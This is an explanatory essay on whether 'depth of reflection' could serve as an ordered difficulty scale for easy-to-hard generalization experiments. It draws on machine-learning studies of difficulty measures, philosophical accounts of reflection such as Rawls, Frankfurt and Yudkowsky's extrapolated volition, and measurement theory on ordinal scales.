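# Measuring depth of reflection as a difficulty scale for generalization experiments

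## How generalization experiments rank difficulty

Depth of reflection is how much reflection went into a judgment. An answer to a moral question that someone still holds after weeks of reading, argument and second thoughts has more of it than a snap answer. To test whether an AI system that has seen only people's quick judgments can predict the ones they would reach after long reflection, researchers would need a way to rank judgments from shallow to deep. Machine-learning researchers already run similar experiments on school science and mathematics, and those experiments show what such a ranking must do and how it can go wrong.

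These experiments study easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trained only on easy items performs well on hard ones. This matters in practice because a language model learns a task from examples with correct answers, and for hard tasks correct answers are scarce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialised physics problems that even PhD holders and PhD students can get wrong up to 40% of the time. If people cannot reliably mark the hard answers, they might still train a model on easy ones and hope the skill carries over. This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system whose work its supervisors cannot easily check.

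### The basic experiment

Researchers start with questions whose answers they know and rank them by some measure of difficulty, which becomes the difficulty axis. They split the ranking into a low part and a high part, often discarding the middle, then train a model on the low part and test it on the high part. To interpret the score, they test two other versions of the model on the same hard questions. One has had no training on the task, and its score sets a floor. The other has trained on hard questions that are not in the test, and its score shows what training could achieve if answers to hard questions were available.

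The experimenters need answers to the hard questions to score the test, even though they never give those answers to the model trained on easy questions.

Hase and colleagues ran this design mainly on Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023. They used four sets of questions: American school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (a part of MMLU), yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts (StrategyQA), and school word problems (GSM8k). They used seven measures of difficulty because people mean several things by "hard".

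| Measure | What it records | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade level (ARC) | School year in which a pupil could typically answer | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| Expert rating (ARC) | An expert's score from 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive skill (ARC) | Place on Bloom's taxonomy, a list running from remembering to evaluating | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 |
| Reasoning steps (GSM8k) | Steps in a solution written by a person | 2–3 | 6–11 |
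| Question length | Words | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |
| Answer length | Characters | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |
| Minimum description length | How poorly smaller models predict the right answer | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |

Of the difficulty measures, only minimum description length is based on how models behave. In the main experiments, "training" meant placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, though in other runs the team adjusted the model's weights using 160 questions.

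To express the result in one number they defined the supervision gap recovered:

Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on the hard test questions. In an invented example, an untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right, a model trained on hard questions gets 60%, and a model trained on easy ones gets 58%. Easy training has closed 8 points of the 10-point gap, so the measure is 80%. A value of 100% means easy training did as well as hard training, and 0% means it gave no improvement over the untrained model. The ratio is sensitive to noise when the gap is small. If hard training had reached only 52%, one point of noise in the easy-trained score would move the result by 50 percentage points.

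That fragility affects how to read Hase and colleagues' main result, that easy training recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. For school science, the estimates run from 96% to 100% depending on the measure, with an interval of ±10 points for grade level. The estimate is 79% ± 60 for GSM8k and 72% ± 93 for StrategyQA, and the StrategyQA interval is compatible with no recovery. So the school-science result is fairly solid, but we can learn very little from the StrategyQA result. When the team tested on college-level questions, recovery fell from 74% with eighth-grade training examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

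*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning, scores such a test differently. It uses a "generalization gap", which is accuracy at the difficulties the model trained on minus accuracy at harder ones. This doesn't require a comparison model trained on hard questions, but a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the skill failed to carry over, because even a model that has learned everything training could teach it scores lower on harder questions.

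In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the existing difficulty ranking in MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A model trained on solutions from all levels scored 35.4% on a test spanning all five, while one trained only on easy solutions scored 32.2%. Their main idea was to train a second model, an evaluator, to judge solutions to easy problems, and then use it to choose among many attempted solutions to hard ones. Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so the evaluator's skill might generalize better to harder problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem to choose from, the larger of their two models reached 52.5%.

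Sun and colleagues chose not to report a recovered gap because models with only easy supervision sometimes beat models trained on the full range, in which case the full-range score is not a ceiling. The scores in both papers are now out of date, but experimenters still use the design.

### Time as a ruler

Another way to rank tasks is by how long a person needs to solve them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made this the best-known difficulty scale in the field. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR uses the scale to measure models, but the same ranking of tasks would also work for splitting training data by difficulty.

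Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR times its tasks by recruiting software engineers to attempt them, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaging the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of its 228 tasks, this yields no usable figure, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026), writing as a METR employee in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the long tasks more often have guessed times. The scale is therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks, where an extrapolation would most need it. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting engineers' failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

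Even well-measured human time tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared those estimates with human time. Difficulty rises with human time overall, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, even though human time increases fifteenfold over that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

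METR's latest extension of the suite appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

### Letting the models set the ranking

By 2025, studies of easy-to-hard training had produced contradictory results. Some found that training on easy data works nearly as well as training on hard data, some found that the hardest data works best, and others found that models do best on questions at the difficulty level they trained on. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human measures of difficulty were partly responsible for the disagreement, and built a scale that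 uses no human judgments of difficulty.

They borrowed the method from educational testing. Item response theory takes a grid of right and wrong answers, with test-takers along one side and questions along the other, and estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number, θ, and each question one number, β:

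P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. When every test-taker has answered every question, sorting the questions by difficulty (β) gives the same order as sorting them by the share of test-takers who got them wrong.

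The test-takers here were language models. Kordi and colleagues collected published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for benchmark scores, which gave them between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. They sorted each dataset by estimated difficulty and cut it into ten bins of equal size. Two checks came out well. Newer models from outside the pool also did worse as the bins got harder, and an estimate from a random quarter of the models produced almost the same order as the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. (Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.)

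They then trained seven models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, tested each on the other nine, and compared the scores with the same model's scores before training. Transfer was strongest between adjacent bins and weakened with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from the middle of the range upward. Training on a bin much easier or much harder than the test bin could leave a model worse than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins got worse on the easy ones. Transfer also varied by dataset. ARC showed almost none between any bins, while GSM8K showed a moderate amount in the Qwen family but little in the Llama family.

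Some of the losses may come from the training itself rather than from difficulty. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions, and Kordi and colleagues adjusted every weight in the model over five passes through sets of about that size. On MATH, training on the supplied solutions made every model worse than it had been before training, so the team had to use model-written solutions instead. Such damage could push scores below the baseline, but it would not readily explain why they fall further as the gap widens.

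The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In a planning experiment in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on low-complexity cases helped with harder ones under every method except supervised fine-tuning. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a stronger model's feedback on those attempts. Training on grade-school word problems and training on very hard mathematics led to final average scores less than two points apart.

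### Disagreement between the measures

Hase and colleagues found that the correlations between their difficulty measures were fairly low. Accuracy still fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of the measures, so each seemed to capture something about difficulty. They concluded that experimenters should use several measures.

Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty matched their model-based ranking just as loosely. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty in GSM8K, but −0.08, close to zero, in MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 in MATH and −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. The MATH figures deserve some caution because the leaderboard uses only Level 5 problems, which are all hard and so leave less variation for a measure to track. In one striking mismatch with grade level, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling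 ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving landed in the hardest bin, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam landed in the easiest.

This complicates measuring difficulty by how much thinking a problem requires, as Jung and Jung (2025) propose in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*. They define difficulty as "depth of thought" and measure it by counting the steps in a strong model's written reasoning. Their premise is that problems requiring deeper thought from people should also be harder for models. The position paper reports no experiments to test this premise. The GSM8K figure gives it some support, but the MATH figure does not.

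A ranking by model failure is also flawed, because anything that makes models miss the reference answer counts as difficulty, including an error in that answer. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 5,000 models on GSM8K and looked for features that separate hard questions from easy ones. Multi-step bookkeeping, present in about half the questions, was associated with an extra 1.5 units of difficulty. A flawed reference answer, present in about 1%, was associated with an extra 3.7 units, enough to lower a model's chance of success from 50% to about 2%. Kordi and colleagues checked for the same problem and found five wrong answers in GSM8K's hardest bin. These made up less than 4% of the bin, too few to explain their results.

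The choice of difficulty measure can change what an experiment appears to show. If school grade is a poor guide to what is hard for a model, an "easy" training set chosen by grade will contain many questions that are hard for the model, and success on the "hard" set may not require generalizing from easy to hard. Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated generalization partly for this reason. Human measures are still relevant to the original worry that *people* cannot label the hard cases, because that worry depends on what people find hard, even if the same cases are easy for models. The two kinds of measure therefore address somewhat different questions, and an experimenter has to know which question is at stake before choosing between them.

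### Why anyone wants such an axis for reflection

Some proposals for aligning AI would have a model predict people's idealized values, meaning what they would value under better conditions, such as having more information and more time to think. Researchers can check mild versions of such a prediction. If a model predicts what someone will say about a policy after an afternoon with the relevant facts, researchers can give the person that afternoon and then ask. The person's answer serves as the reference judgment, equivalent to the answer in an answer key. Researchers can't check a prediction of what people would endorse after centuries of further thought. Hase and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own field, saying that their results may not extend to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, where hardly any amount of human effort yields a reliable label.

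Easy-to-hard experiments suggest a partial way around this. Researchers could train a predictor on judgments made with little reflection, test it on the most reflective judgments people can produce, and measure how its accuracy changes with the gap between the two. If its accuracy held steady, that would be some reason to trust it slightly beyond the last level anyone can check. That trust should not extend far, because Kordi and colleagues found that success one bin up did not guarantee success five bins up. The method also assumes that the levels, whether they consist of hours of deliberation or something else, have a real order.

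Here the ranking also determines which answers count as correct, unlike in mathematics, where a word problem has the same correct answer whichever difficulty bin it is in. A person may answer a moral question one way on first hearing and another way a month later, and the ranking determines which answer the predictor has to match. A mistake in the ranking would therefore put wrong answers in the answer key.

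## What "depth of reflection" can mean

A hypothetical meat-eater, Nora, says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. Before researchers can find out whether she would still say so after deeper reflection, they have to decide what "deeper" means. They could measure how much thinking she does, or the condition of her beliefs afterward. They could also measure how far she has gone from wanting meat to endorsing that want, and then to endorsing that endorsement. Or they could measure how far her eventual view is from anything she would accept today. People often treat these four notions as one because they often increase together, but they can differ for the same judgment.

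### Amount of thinking

On the simplest reading, the depth of a judgment is the amount of reflection a person did between hearing the question and answering it. This could be measured in hours, steps of reasoning, or different arguments considered. Nora's lunchtime answer took three seconds and involved no arguments. If she spends a month of evenings working through twelve arguments, her answer at the end is deeper in this sense, whatever it is, so researchers can record the amount of reflection without looking at the answer.

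Measuring depth of reflection requires deciding which thinking counts. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, defines reflection as second-order reasoning, meaning reasoning guided by considerations about one's own beliefs or the reasons for them. Nora might ask whether she believes eating meat is fine only because her parents did, which is a question about her own belief. Or she might ask whether the fact that animals eat one another is a good reason for people to eat them, which is a question about whether a reason supports a belief. Both count as reflection, whether she does it alone or in an argument with friends, but simply remembering steaks she enjoyed does not.

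The units can give different results, since Nora could spend the whole month on a single argument. Counting arguments is also flawed because people can produce reasons after they have made up their minds. Ambardekar recounts a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to judge stockings laid out in a row. People chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left, then explained their choice by the knit, weave or workmanship. If Nora defends her bacon in the same way, a count of her arguments would include reasons that had no part in her judgment.

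### The state that reflection leaves behind

Depth can instead describe the result of reflection. On this reading, a judgment is deep if the beliefs around it are well informed, fit together, and would survive further thought, no matter how long the person took to reach it.

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of such a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he starts from "considered judgments", which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit these judgments, and revises principles or judgments until the two agree, which is reflective equilibrium. The equilibrium is narrow if the person has only made their initial judgments consistent, and wide if they have also considered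 a broad range of principles, arguments and background theories. Ideally they would consider all of them, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

Suppose Nora eats pigs but would never eat a dog. She could reach a narrow equilibrium by adopting the principle that it is wrong to eat the kinds of animals people keep as companions. To reach a wide one, she would also have to consider why companionship should matter and what biologists know about pigs' minds, and she might abandon one of her judgments.

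The distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium makes the amount of thinking matter again, because an equilibrium is only wide if the person has considered many arguments. One quality of a good state can also improve while another gets worse. With her principle about companions, Nora is coherent but badly informed. If she then learned that pigs suffer much as dogs do, she would be better informed but, for a while, less coherent. Stability is harder still to judge, because someone has to wait, or challenge her, and see whether she changes her mind. And a person can satisfy all of Rawls's starting conditions and still be confidently and grossly mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes.

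### Levels of endorsement

A different tradition treats reflection as stepping back from one's desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires to do things from second-order desires to have or not to have certain desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

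Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain, but never does. The other acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which that is. Frankfurt calls the second addict a "wanton", but says a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants. A person can therefore think a great deal without ever going beyond the first level.

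Nora has a first-order desire for bacon. If she is glad to let that desire determine what she orders, she endorses it at the second level, and if she approves of being glad, she reaches a third. If she instead wanted her reluctance to harm animals to determine what she orders, but her desire for bacon always did, she would be like the unwilling addict.

The numbered levels suggest a scale, but Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to them. He thinks common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop people from moving to higher levels forever. He also thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one desire, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no question about them.

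Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. If Nora can be indifferent to which of her first-order desires wins, she can be just as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins, and the same is true at every level above. A "decisive commitment" is still arbitrary if it means only that she refuses to consider any higher-order desires. Frankfurt later proposed a different stopping point, a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). This does end the regress, but a complacent person would be satisfied immediately.

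Frankfurt and Watson were arguing about which desires are truly a person's own, not proposing a measure of reflection, but Watson's objection applies to such a measure too. If a higher level has no authority just because it is higher, a third-level endorsement is not deeper just because it is third. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the same point that higher-order attitudes in theories of this kind need not be especially rational or well informed. Nora, for example, could see an advertisement and decide within a second that she wants to be a hearty carnivore. Watson also thinks people don't usually decide by moving up through levels of desire. In his view, they first ask which course of action is most worth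 taking, and ask about their own desires later, if at all.

*Responsibility for Self* (Taylor, 1976) starts from Frankfurt's idea but locates depth in the language people use to assess their desires. A "simple weigher" asks which option is more attractive, such as eating now or swimming first. A "strong evaluator" also classes desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, and asks what kind of life they belong to. In one of Taylor's examples, a person can treat overeating as a problem of cholesterol or as a matter of dignity and degradation. Nora could likewise weigh the taste of bacon against her blood pressure, or ask whether eating it is callous.

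This comes close to what people mean when they call someone shallow, but using it as a measure would mean taking sides in a moral dispute. Taylor says that a complete utilitarian, who reduces every such contrast to quantities of satisfaction, would be "an impossibly shallow character". A utilitarian who had spent twenty years thinking about the ethics of meat would therefore score low because of the theory they had reached.

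### Distance from the present self

The fourth notion comes from Yudkowsky (2004). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, wherever those wants agree. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Learning that one fact would change his request. But Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to build one, and the different people he might become along the way would probably build different AIs.

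Yudkowsky defined three quantities, distance, spread and muddle, to describe such gaps. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant. Distance has named grades, beginning with the person's actual decision.

| Term | Yudkowsky's definition | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | The actual decision | She orders the bacon |
| Short distance | A wish the person would readily agree with if someone explained it | She would refuse this bacon if she knew how the farm treated its pigs |
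| Medium distance | A wish that would take extended education and argument to accept, and would then seem obvious in retrospect | She would give up pork after a year of studying ethics and animal minds |
| Long distance | A wish the present self finds incomprehensible, as opposed to outrageous | She would hold a view of animals built on concepts she does not have |
| Spread | The extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random | A year of reflection has a 60% chance of turning her against meat, depending on whom she meets |
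| Muddle | Self-contradiction | If she gave up meat she would find the scruple silly, and if she kept eating it she would feel ashamed |

His general definition of distance combines how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's current self with how far the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps. The two can vary separately. A long chain of firm steps may be very hard to explain, while a wild guess about what Nora will want next year may be easy for her to understand.

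Distance also depends on where someone starts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky places this change at medium distance, but suspects that people would consider it short if they routinely modified their own minds. Similarly, a lifelong vegetarian already holds, at ground zero, a view that Nora might reach only at medium distance. A researcher who ranked their two judgments by distance would be comparing their starting points as much as their reflection.

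People usually give a judgment more weight when it rests on more reflection, but Yudkowsky wants his AI to give an extrapolated wish *less* weight as its distance and spread grow, especially when the wish is for something to happen rather than to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. His caution makes sense because he is weighing predictions, which become less reliable the further they reach. If Nora actually completed her year of study, though, her conclusion would not deserve less weight just because today's Nora would have struggled to follow it.

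According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Most of these conditions concern how much people think and the quality of the state they reach.

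### Where the four notions disagree

Suppose Nora lies awake every night for a month, returning to the same two thoughts, that animals eat each other and that everyone else eats meat. After many hours, she is no better informed, her beliefs are no more coherent, she has endorsed nothing at a higher level, and she has not moved past her starting point. This may be common. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used findings from psychology to argue that reflection often fails to change people's minds for the better. Ambardekar answers that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone, and does not show the same for people who reason together.

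Suppose she spends that month on the strongest arguments against eating meat, finds answers to them, and still orders the bacon. Her verdict matches both her earlier one and the insomniac's, but she now knows more and can answer objections that would have silenced her at lunch. An unchanged verdict can follow deep reflection, so researchers who measured depth by change of mind would wrongly rate this judgment as shallow.

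In the opposite case, Nora changes her mind within a minute. She refuses to eat dogs because they suffer and form attachments, and a friend points out that pigs do too. She agrees at once and gives up pork for good. Her new judgment took hardly any thought, and the distance is short because she agreed as soon as she heard the argument. Her beliefs are nevertheless more coherent than before, and they turn out to be stable. But a bad argument can also seem decisive for a minute, so at the time neither Nora nor an observer could be sure that this one was good.

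### Thin and thick reflection

Researchers who choose to measure the amount of reflection must also define what counts as reflection. Philosophers have argued about this in a dispute over surveys. Experimental philosophers ask members of the public about thought experiments, and have found that the answers shift with things that should not matter, such as the order of the cases. Some critics reply that only the products of careful reflection count, not quick survey answers.

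Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Second Thought* that the strength of this reply depends on what reflection is. On what they call the thin conception, a judgment is reflective if it results from deliberation that involves attention, focus and mental effort. Thicker conceptions have stricter requirements. For Kauppinen, whom they quote, reflective judgments come from Socratic dialogue, in which a questioner varies the examples, draws out implications and offers alternative interpretations. Ludwig, in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, looks for judgments that rest solely on a person's competence with the concepts involved.

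Nora would satisfy the thin conception by concentrating on the question for an hour. For the Socratic conception, someone would have to ask her whether she would say the same about dogs, and whether by "nothing wrong" she means that eating meat is harmless or only that it is permitted. She probably could not satisfy Ludwig's conception at all, because her view of meat depends partly on what she believes about animals and farms, and she cannot get those beliefs from understanding the word "wrong".

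Kneer and colleagues similarly argue that the thicker the conception of reflection, the less likely philosophers' own judgments are to meet it. They also object that a thick definition can settle the argument by stipulation. Much of experimental philosophy studies how judgments respond to pragmatic factors, such as what a phrase suggests beyond its literal meaning. If a judgment counts as reflective only when it rests on conceptual competence alone, those studies concern unreflective judgments by definition, and no experiment could show that these factors sway reflective people too.

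The charge is fair against Ludwig's definition, but not against every thick one. "Half an hour of questioning by a trained interviewer" is a thick standard, but it leaves open what Nora will conclude and whether the order of the questions will influence her, while "a judgment free of bias" at least partly settles both. The thin conception also has a weakness, since Nora could concentrate for an hour on a misreading of the question. Kneer and colleagues adopt it for their experiments partly because psychologists already have tools for producing and measuring that kind of effort.

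A workable definition should therefore describe what the person does. This favours defining depth as the amount of reflection behind a judgment, stating the kind of reflection, and measuring the quality of the resulting state separately. Experiments can then test whether more reflection leaves people better informed, more coherent or more stable in their views.

### Hard questions and deep judgments

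In the school-science experiments, difficulty is a property of the question, so it doesn't depend on who answers or how long they think. Depth is a property of a judgment, which is one person's answer to one question on one occasion. We can write difficulty as a function *d(q)* of the question *q*, and depth as a function *r(p, q, t)* that also depends on the person *p* and the occasion *t*. Nora's lunchtime answer and her answer a month later have the same *q* but different values of *r*.

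The two can vary independently:

| | Judged in three seconds | Judged after a month of reading and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question: is it wrong to torment a cat for fun? | Yes | Yes, with better reasons |
| Hard question: is it wrong to eat meat? | No, says Nora | Unknown until she has done it |

The two dimensions are easy to confuse because the same unit can measure either. METR uses minutes to measure the difficulty of a task, but minutes can also measure the thinking behind Nora's judgment. Jung and Jung's "depth of thought" is a measure of difficulty despite its name, because it describes a problem.

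Training a model on easy moral questions and testing it on hard ones would repeat the design used for school science. If people had answered all the questions with equal care, the results would not show whether the model can predict how reflection changes a judgment. To test that, researchers need judgments of the same questions at several depths. Sorting answers by how long people took is not enough, because people may think longer about harder questions. The deep judgments would then mostly concern hard questions, and a model's errors on them could come from either the depth or the difficulty. The informative questions are those on which reflection changes at least some people's minds. On whether it is wrong to torment cats, for example, a model could score perfectly at every depth by repeating people's first answers.

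## What makes a measure an ordered scale

Suppose researchers ask several hundred people whether it is wrong to eat meat, and give some of them one minute to think, some four and some sixteen. The researchers want to run an extrapolation test, which means training a predictor on judgments up to some depth of reflection and scoring it only on deeper ones, so they need to order the judgments by depth. Sorting them by minutes gives that order only if people reflect more when they have more time, which is an empirical question.

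The same problem can arise in physics. Someone could try to measure temperature by the height of water in a narrow glass tube. The column usually rises as the water warms, but water contracts as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so near freezing a lower column can mean warmer water. Ranking the readings by height would therefore not always rank them by temperature. Minutes of reflection would fail as a scale in a similar way if people's minds wandered after the fourth minute, or if they spent the extra time going over the same two thoughts, as Nora did on her sleepless nights.

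Researchers could avoid the problem by defining depth as minutes. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means only a set of measuring operations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly different quantities, and so are depth in minutes and depth in arguments. This definition is legitimate, but it makes the experiment less useful. Proposals to predict people's idealized values depend on the hope that reflection improves judgment, and a result about minutes is relevant to that hope only if more minutes mean more reflection.

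### Complete and partial orders

Write *a* ≽ *b* for "judgment *a* has at least as much reflection behind it as judgment *b*". This relation is a weak order if it has two properties:

- Completeness: for any two judgments, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*. If both hold, the judgments are tied.
- Transitivity: if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*.

Completeness and transitivity are enough to justify numbering a finite set of judgments by depth. We can group tied judgments into levels and give each judgment the number of levels at or below its own, so the lowest level gets 1 and the next gets 2. If *a* is at least as deep as *b* (*a* ≽ *b*), then by transitivity every level counted for *b* also counts for *a*, so *a*'s number is at least as large. If *a* ≽ *b* is false, then by completeness *b* is deeper, and *b*'s number is larger because *b*'s own level counts for *b* but not for *a*. Therefore,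 *a*'s number is at least as large as *b*'s exactly when *a* ≽ *b*.

*Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, a summary of the physicist's views, explains that some operation must first demonstrate the order of a scale. People can compare two rods by laying them side by side, or two minerals by seeing which scratches the other. Nobody has an equally direct way to compare the reflection behind two judgments, so researchers must rely on indirect signs such as minutes, arguments or ratings.

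If a comparison is transitive but not complete, it gives only a partial order. Suppose Nora has considered arguments about animal suffering and climate change, while her brother has considered arguments about animal suffering and farmers' livelihoods. Both have considered more than a friend who thought only about suffering, but neither has considered everything the other has. Researchers could still use one chain within the partial order, from suffering alone, to suffering and climate, to all three, but they could not place everyone on a single axis. A later section shows how quickly such incomparable pairs multiply.

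### Six conditions

A measure of depth has to meet six conditions before it can serve as the axis of an extrapolation test. Each could fail.

| | Condition | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can compare any two levels | For some pairs, they have no grounds for calling either level deeper or for calling the two tied |
| 2 | The comparisons are transitive | Raters repeatedly put A above B, B above C, and C above A |
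| 3 | Judgments change systematically from level to level | Answers at different levels differ no more than answers from two groups at the same level, or the differences disappear in a new sample |
| 4 | Different measures of depth broadly agree | Minutes, arguments considered and ratings put the same judgments in unrelated orders |
| 5 | A level means the same whatever route led to it | Groups that reach one level by different, randomly chosen routes differ as much as groups at different levels |
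| 6 | Reference judgments exist above the training range | Nobody can supply judgments deeper than those in the training set |

Minutes automatically pass the tests of comparison and transitivity, but so does the height of the water column, so passing them is no evidence that a measure tracks depth. The tests matter more when raters compare judgments directly. Suppose raters call one judgment deeper than another if it does better on two of three criteria: how informed, coherent and stable it is. Judgment A is the most informed, followed by B and then C. On coherence the order is B, C, A, and on stability it is C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though each criterion by itself gives a consistent order.

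Ties can also break transitivity. A rater might see no difference between judgments made after 20 and 22 minutes, or between 22 and 24, but notice one between 20 and 24. Levels as far apart as 1, 4 and 16 minutes make this less likely.

Systematic change is harder to test for judgments than for difficulty. Hase and colleagues could check their measures against an expected direction, since models should be less accurate on harder questions. Researchers have no answer key for which way reflection should move opinion on meat, but they can check whether opinions shift and whether the shift recurs with new people. They also need a comparison group that waits just as long while doing something else, because opinions might shift with time alone. If they find no consistent shift beyond the comparison group's, the levels could still differ in depth, but they would be useless for testing extrapolation.

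The demand for agreement comes from psychology, where researchers often check a test by seeing whether different procedures for measuring the same trait give consistent results, a form of construct validation. Difficulty measures have a mixed record. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in language models, compared human ratings of problem difficulty with the results of 35 models. The ratings had a rank correlation of −0.52 with the models' average accuracy, negative as expected, but only 0.34 with difficulty estimated by item response theory. No theory establishes how much agreement is enough for depth, so researchers should choose a threshold before they see the data. Agreement can also mislead, because a talkative person may take more minutes and list more arguments without reflecting more than a quiet one.

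If the measures disagree, depth may have too many aspects for one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that this is true of poverty and social exclusion. They call these "Ballung" concepts, meaning their scope is fuzzy and varies with context, and say that such concepts need several measures or a table of indices. Depth could well be another, given how easily the amount of Nora's thinking failed to match the quality of the beliefs it left her with. Researchers would then have to run a separate test for each measure and name the measure in the result.

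The condition about routes requires that groups taking different routes to a level end up with about the same mix of answers. Individuals at that level can still disagree, since two people can reflect equally deeply and reach opposite conclusions. If people who read the case for eating meat before the case against it mostly approve of eating meat, and people who read the same essays in the opposite order mostly disapprove, then "has read both essays" does not define a single set of reference judgments. If the two groups still differ after further reflection, this is path dependence.

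The last condition is partly practical, because volunteers must have time to reflect for as long as the top level requires, whether that is an hour or a year. The measure must also still order depth correctly at the top level. Minutes of reflection might order depth well from 1 to 16 but stop doing so at 600, when people are exhausted.

### What an order does and does not allow

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. In response, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes several kinds of scale, each of which allows different calculations. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 to 10 by which mineral scratches which. On an interval scale,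 such as Celsius, the size of the differences also has meaning, so the step from 2° to 3° is as large as the step from 4° to 5°.

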